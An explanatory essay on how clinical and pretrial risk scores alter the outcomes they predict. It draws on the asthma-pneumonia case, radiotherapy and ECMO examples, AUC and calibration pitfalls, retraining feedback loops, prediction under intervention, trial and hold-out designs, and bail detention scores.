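In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One of its methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than average. If hospitals had sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, the patients would have lost the care that kept them alive.

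Testing the model on more patients wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression because they could see and correct its weight for asthma, but couldn't tell what else the neural networks had learned. The networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk, for example, if hospitals treated them aggressively too.

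Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 of the project's patients, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these effects too. An expert who notices such a term can delete or reverse it, but the term would not have looked odd if good care had only reduced a high risk to an average one.

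Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that an insurer could use it as it stands. The insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they will get, while the doctor is still deciding what that care should be.

Let s be the share of similar patients who received the treatment in the past. If treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike, the recorded risk is

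s × p1 + (1 − s) × p0

Suppose intensive care cuts the risk of death for patients with asthma from 30% to 5%, and 90% of past patients received it. Their recorded risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.5%. That is a correct prediction under past care, but it is a quarter of the risk without intensive care. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the recorded figure the risk "under current care". They give QRISK3 as a modern example. British doctors use it to decide who should start taking statins, but its developers ignored the statins that patients started during the study. Someone may therefore have a low score partly because similar patients took the drug.

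Adding treatment to the model as another predictor doesn't solve this. PREDICT, a model built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes whether a person takes blood pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes them, van Geloven and colleagues calculate a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry to "no drugs" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. The likely explanation is that doctors prescribe these drugs to people who are already at higher risk for reasons the model leaves out, so she would be unwise to stop taking them. A model built only from people who don't take the drugs would also predict about 11%, because those people tend to be healthier.

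### A harmful score that looks accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) models a hospital that acts on such predictions by treating every patient whose predicted probability of an outcome is above a cut-off. The outcome may be bad, such as a heart attack, or good, such as survival. If it is survival, the hospital treats the patients with the best prospects, as it might when a treatment is scarce or hard to bear.

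By their definitions, a score can be both harmful and self-fulfilling. It is harmful if some group of patients has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using it.

In one example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a score that uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will be alive in six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

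In this illustrative example, each group has 100 patients. Radiotherapy does nothing for patients with slow-growing tumours but raises six-month survival from 30% to 50% for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
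| Alive at six months, all patients | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| AUC of the score | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For a score with only two values, the AUC is the average of two shares. Here, they are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing tumours. Before the change, these were 70 of 120 and 50 of 80, giving an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards, both are 70 of 100, and the AUC is 0.70. The score seems to have become better at telling patients apart, even though twenty more people have died.

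The centre ranked patients by prognosis when it should have ranked them by how much they would benefit from radiotherapy. It could have spared just as many people the side effects by withdrawing radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, and nobody would have died sooner.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a score's AUC can't fall after a hospital starts using it if the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival and the hospital gives it to the patients with the best prospects. This holds however accurate the score was at first, so a high AUC in earlier tests doesn't rule out harm. In their simulations, harmful scores kept or improved their AUC even with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. They don't show how often this happens with real patients, but doctors do use some scores to decide against treating patients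 with poor prospects. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to keep doctors from overtreating such patients.

"Harmful" here refers only to the predicted outcome. Withdrawing a gruelling treatment that raises survival by one percentage point would count as harmful, although many patients might prefer to go without it.

### What a rise or fall in AUC means

A risk score's AUC can fall because clinicians use the score to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a score rates 100 people as high risk and 100 as low risk, and without a preventive drug their heart attack rates are 30% and 10%. A clinic then gives the drug to the high-risk group, and that group's rate falls to 20%. There are 10 fewer heart attacks, but the score's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.60 because the two groups' rates are now closer.

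Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each case:

| Who gets treatment under the score | Past policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best prospects | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with the best prospects | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at highest risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
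| Patients at highest risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table's conclusions hold because only one group's treatment changes in each row. In the radiotherapy example in the top row, patients with slow-growing tumours are treated as before, so the gap between the groups can widen only if the other patients do worse. In the heart drug example in the bottom row, the gap narrows because the drug helps the high-risk group.

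The reasoning depends on the strong assumptions that the score uses a single yes-or-no fact, the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real scores use many facts, and doctors usually treated only some patients before the score arrived. A small change in AUC may also be due to chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for cases where a hospital has adopted a score without a proper evaluation and wants to check afterwards whether the score may have done harm.

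The radiotherapy score predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but after the change only 30% did. Checking calibration would have revealed this problem, which did not show up in the AUC, though an influx of sicker patients could have produced the same gap.

Perfect calibration isn't reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score calibrated on past data stays calibrated in use only if, for every group, the treatment either didn't change or doesn't affect the outcome. They conclude that such a score is useless for treatment decisions, which is right if only the predicted outcome matters. But if the centre had stopped treating the slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, the score would have stayed calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

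### Retraining can lock in a mistake

Hospitals often respond to a fall in accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. In the radiotherapy example, a retrained score would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It would be calibrated and have an AUC of 0.70, and the centre would have no reason to suspect that half of such patients used to survive.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. The next version of the model gives such patients a 0% chance. If ECMO technology improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find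 out whether it could now save such patients.

Successful treatment can also mislead a hospital about its model's accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and steroids, the blood pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Suppose the true risk for some kind of patient is 30% without treatment and 10% with it, and the hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. After retraining on treated patients, the model predicts 10%, so staff stop treating these patients and their risk goes back to 30%. The next round of retraining restores the warning, but patients go untreated in the meantime.

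Some models are inaccurate for reasons other than successful treatment. Liu and colleagues recount that a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an outside test, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment could explain results like this. Suppose the model had really caught 70 of every 100 patients heading for sepsis. The 30 it missed would make up 67% of the remaining cases only if staff had prevented sepsis in about 55 of the other 70. The model was probably just weak, since none of the sepsis trials suggests an effect nearly that large.

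Official guidance has been slow to address the problem. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the American and European medicines regulators recommend monitoring models after deployment, but mostly for predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect the model's later performance.

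### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

The most direct remedy is to predict a patient's risk under each option, for example with and without a statin. Researchers call this prediction under intervention. It gives both p0 and p1, which the decision rule needs. A later change in how often doctors prescribe the drug doesn't by itself make either prediction wrong.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) develops models of this kind for cardiovascular disease, using the records of 4 million people in the UK. Researchers commonly take a drug's effect from randomised trials and hold it constant in the model, which works at a patient's first visit but can fail at the next one.

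Suppose a man has a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a risk of 20%, and a drug cuts that risk by a fifth, to 16%, entirely by lowering his blood pressure to 130. When he comes back, the doctor enters both the drug and the new blood pressure into the risk model. The lower pressure already brings the predicted risk down to 16%, and the model then takes off another fifth for the drug, which gives 12.8%. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this double counting by using the blood pressure from before treatment.

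They also wanted the model to cover changes in diet and exercise, which medical records rarely capture, so they modelled each intervention through its effect on measures such as blood pressure and weight. This made calibration worse, with an average gap of 0.5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Using an ordinary prediction model for the first visit and a separate component for later changes reduced the gap to 0.1 points.

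A model can be well calibrated on patients' actual outcomes and still be wrong about the option they didn't take, because that prediction depends on assumptions. Sperrin and colleagues have to know which factors affect which, and they assume that two interventions that lower blood pressure equally also reduce the resulting risk equally. They also assume that blood pressure wouldn't have changed without the drug, which becomes less plausible as the years pass. Models that estimate treatment effects from ordinary hospital records also have to account for information that doctors had but didn't record.

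Developers can test predictions of baseline risk more convincingly with data from a randomised trial of the treatment. The control group did not receive the treatment, so its outcomes show how well the score predicts Y(0), but this test ignores everyone in the treatment group. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows that simply averaging the AUCs from the two groups can lead a hospital to pick the worse of two models. A score that gives high ranks to the people the treatment helps most will appear inaccurate in the treatment group, because the treatment prevents the outcomes the score predicted.

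Chen and colleagues instead reweight the treated patients to resemble people who would or wouldn't have had the outcome without treatment. On simulated and real data, this picked the better model more reliably than using the control group alone. But the method still needs data from a trial, and many hospitals assign help by a fixed rule, such as a follow-up call for everyone above a certain score, which leaves them no untreated high-risk patients to learn from.

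### Trials, hold-out groups and monitoring

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test of a score to be a trial that randomises caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes. A large enough trial would have shown that the radiotherapy policy was harmful, because survival would have been 50% in one group and 60% in the other. Balcarcel and colleagues agree but point out that trials can take years, by which time the hospital may have changed both the model and its patients' care.

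A hospital can also keep a smaller comparison running. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of how predictions alter outcomes, describes hold-out sets, which are groups of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Developers can retrain the model on these patients' outcomes, which its predictions haven't affected. But if the score helps, patients in the hold-out set miss the benefit, and the review acknowledges that hold-out sets are hard to implement for a model that predicts death.

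Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose checking for such effects before anyone builds a model. Researchers assign a "high" or "low" prediction to each person at random and compare the outcomes. If a is the outcome rate after one prediction and b the rate after the other, their formula for the number of people needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is

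N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

By this calculation, distinguishing 30% from 25% takes about 610 people per group, and distinguishing 30% from 29% takes about 16,000. Studies of these sizes would detect the difference only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly twice as many people. The test can also miss predictions that help some people and harm others, because the effects may cancel out. It would be hard to justify giving doctors random predictions about real patients, so the method seems better suited to settings such as online recommendations.

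Where randomising isn't possible, hospitals can still record which patients receive treatment and how they fare, in groups chosen in advance, as well as how well the score predicts. In the radiotherapy example, a chart of survival by tumour type would have shown the fall from 50% to 30%, though, as with other before-and-after comparisons, something else could have caused it. For models that hospitals keep retraining, *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) proposes comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off for action, though this provides little evidence about patients far from it.

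### How far this applies to bail

Detaining a defendant prevents the outcome that a pretrial score predicts, such as missing court, whereas a patient in intensive care can still die. Suppose judges detain 80 of 100 defendants with a certain record, and 6 of the 20 they release miss court. A developer who counted the detained defendants as successes would put the risk at 6%, repeating the asthma mistake. Counting only the released defendants gives 30%, which avoids that mistake but introduces the problem of selective labels.

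The table of AUC changes can't show whether a detention policy is beneficial. For example, a worthless score might label 100 defendants "high risk" and 100 "low risk" when 20% of each group would miss court if released. If a court that used to release everyone jails the whole high-risk group, none of them miss court, and the AUC falls from 0.50 to 0.22. Under the table's bottom row, this policy counts as beneficial. It prevents 20 missed hearings, but jailing 100 defendants at random would prevent about as many, and the table doesn't account for the harm of jail. Excluding detained defendants from the calculation doesn't solve the problem, because nobody with a high score would remain to compare with the low-risk group.

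Before trial, using a bail score is therefore more likely to make its prediction untestable than to make it come true. Over a longer period, the score could become self-fulfilling if detention leads to later arrests, which can add points to a defendant's next PSA score. This is plausible, but the two PSA trials found no significant rise in new arrests.

The problem shrinks when courts release more people, because they then observe more outcomes. Liu and colleagues note that New Jersey has detained far fewer people before trial since its 2017 reform. Its recent records should therefore be a better basis for a score than its old ones. A score built on the old records may be wrong about the kinds of people judges have only recently begun to release.

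The more decisions a score changes, the more it distorts its future data. The PSA changed fairly few decisions in Dane County and Utah, so most of the distortion in those courts' records still comes from the judges' habits. A court that jailed everyone above a fixed cut-off would soon have no evidence about whether the cut-off was right.
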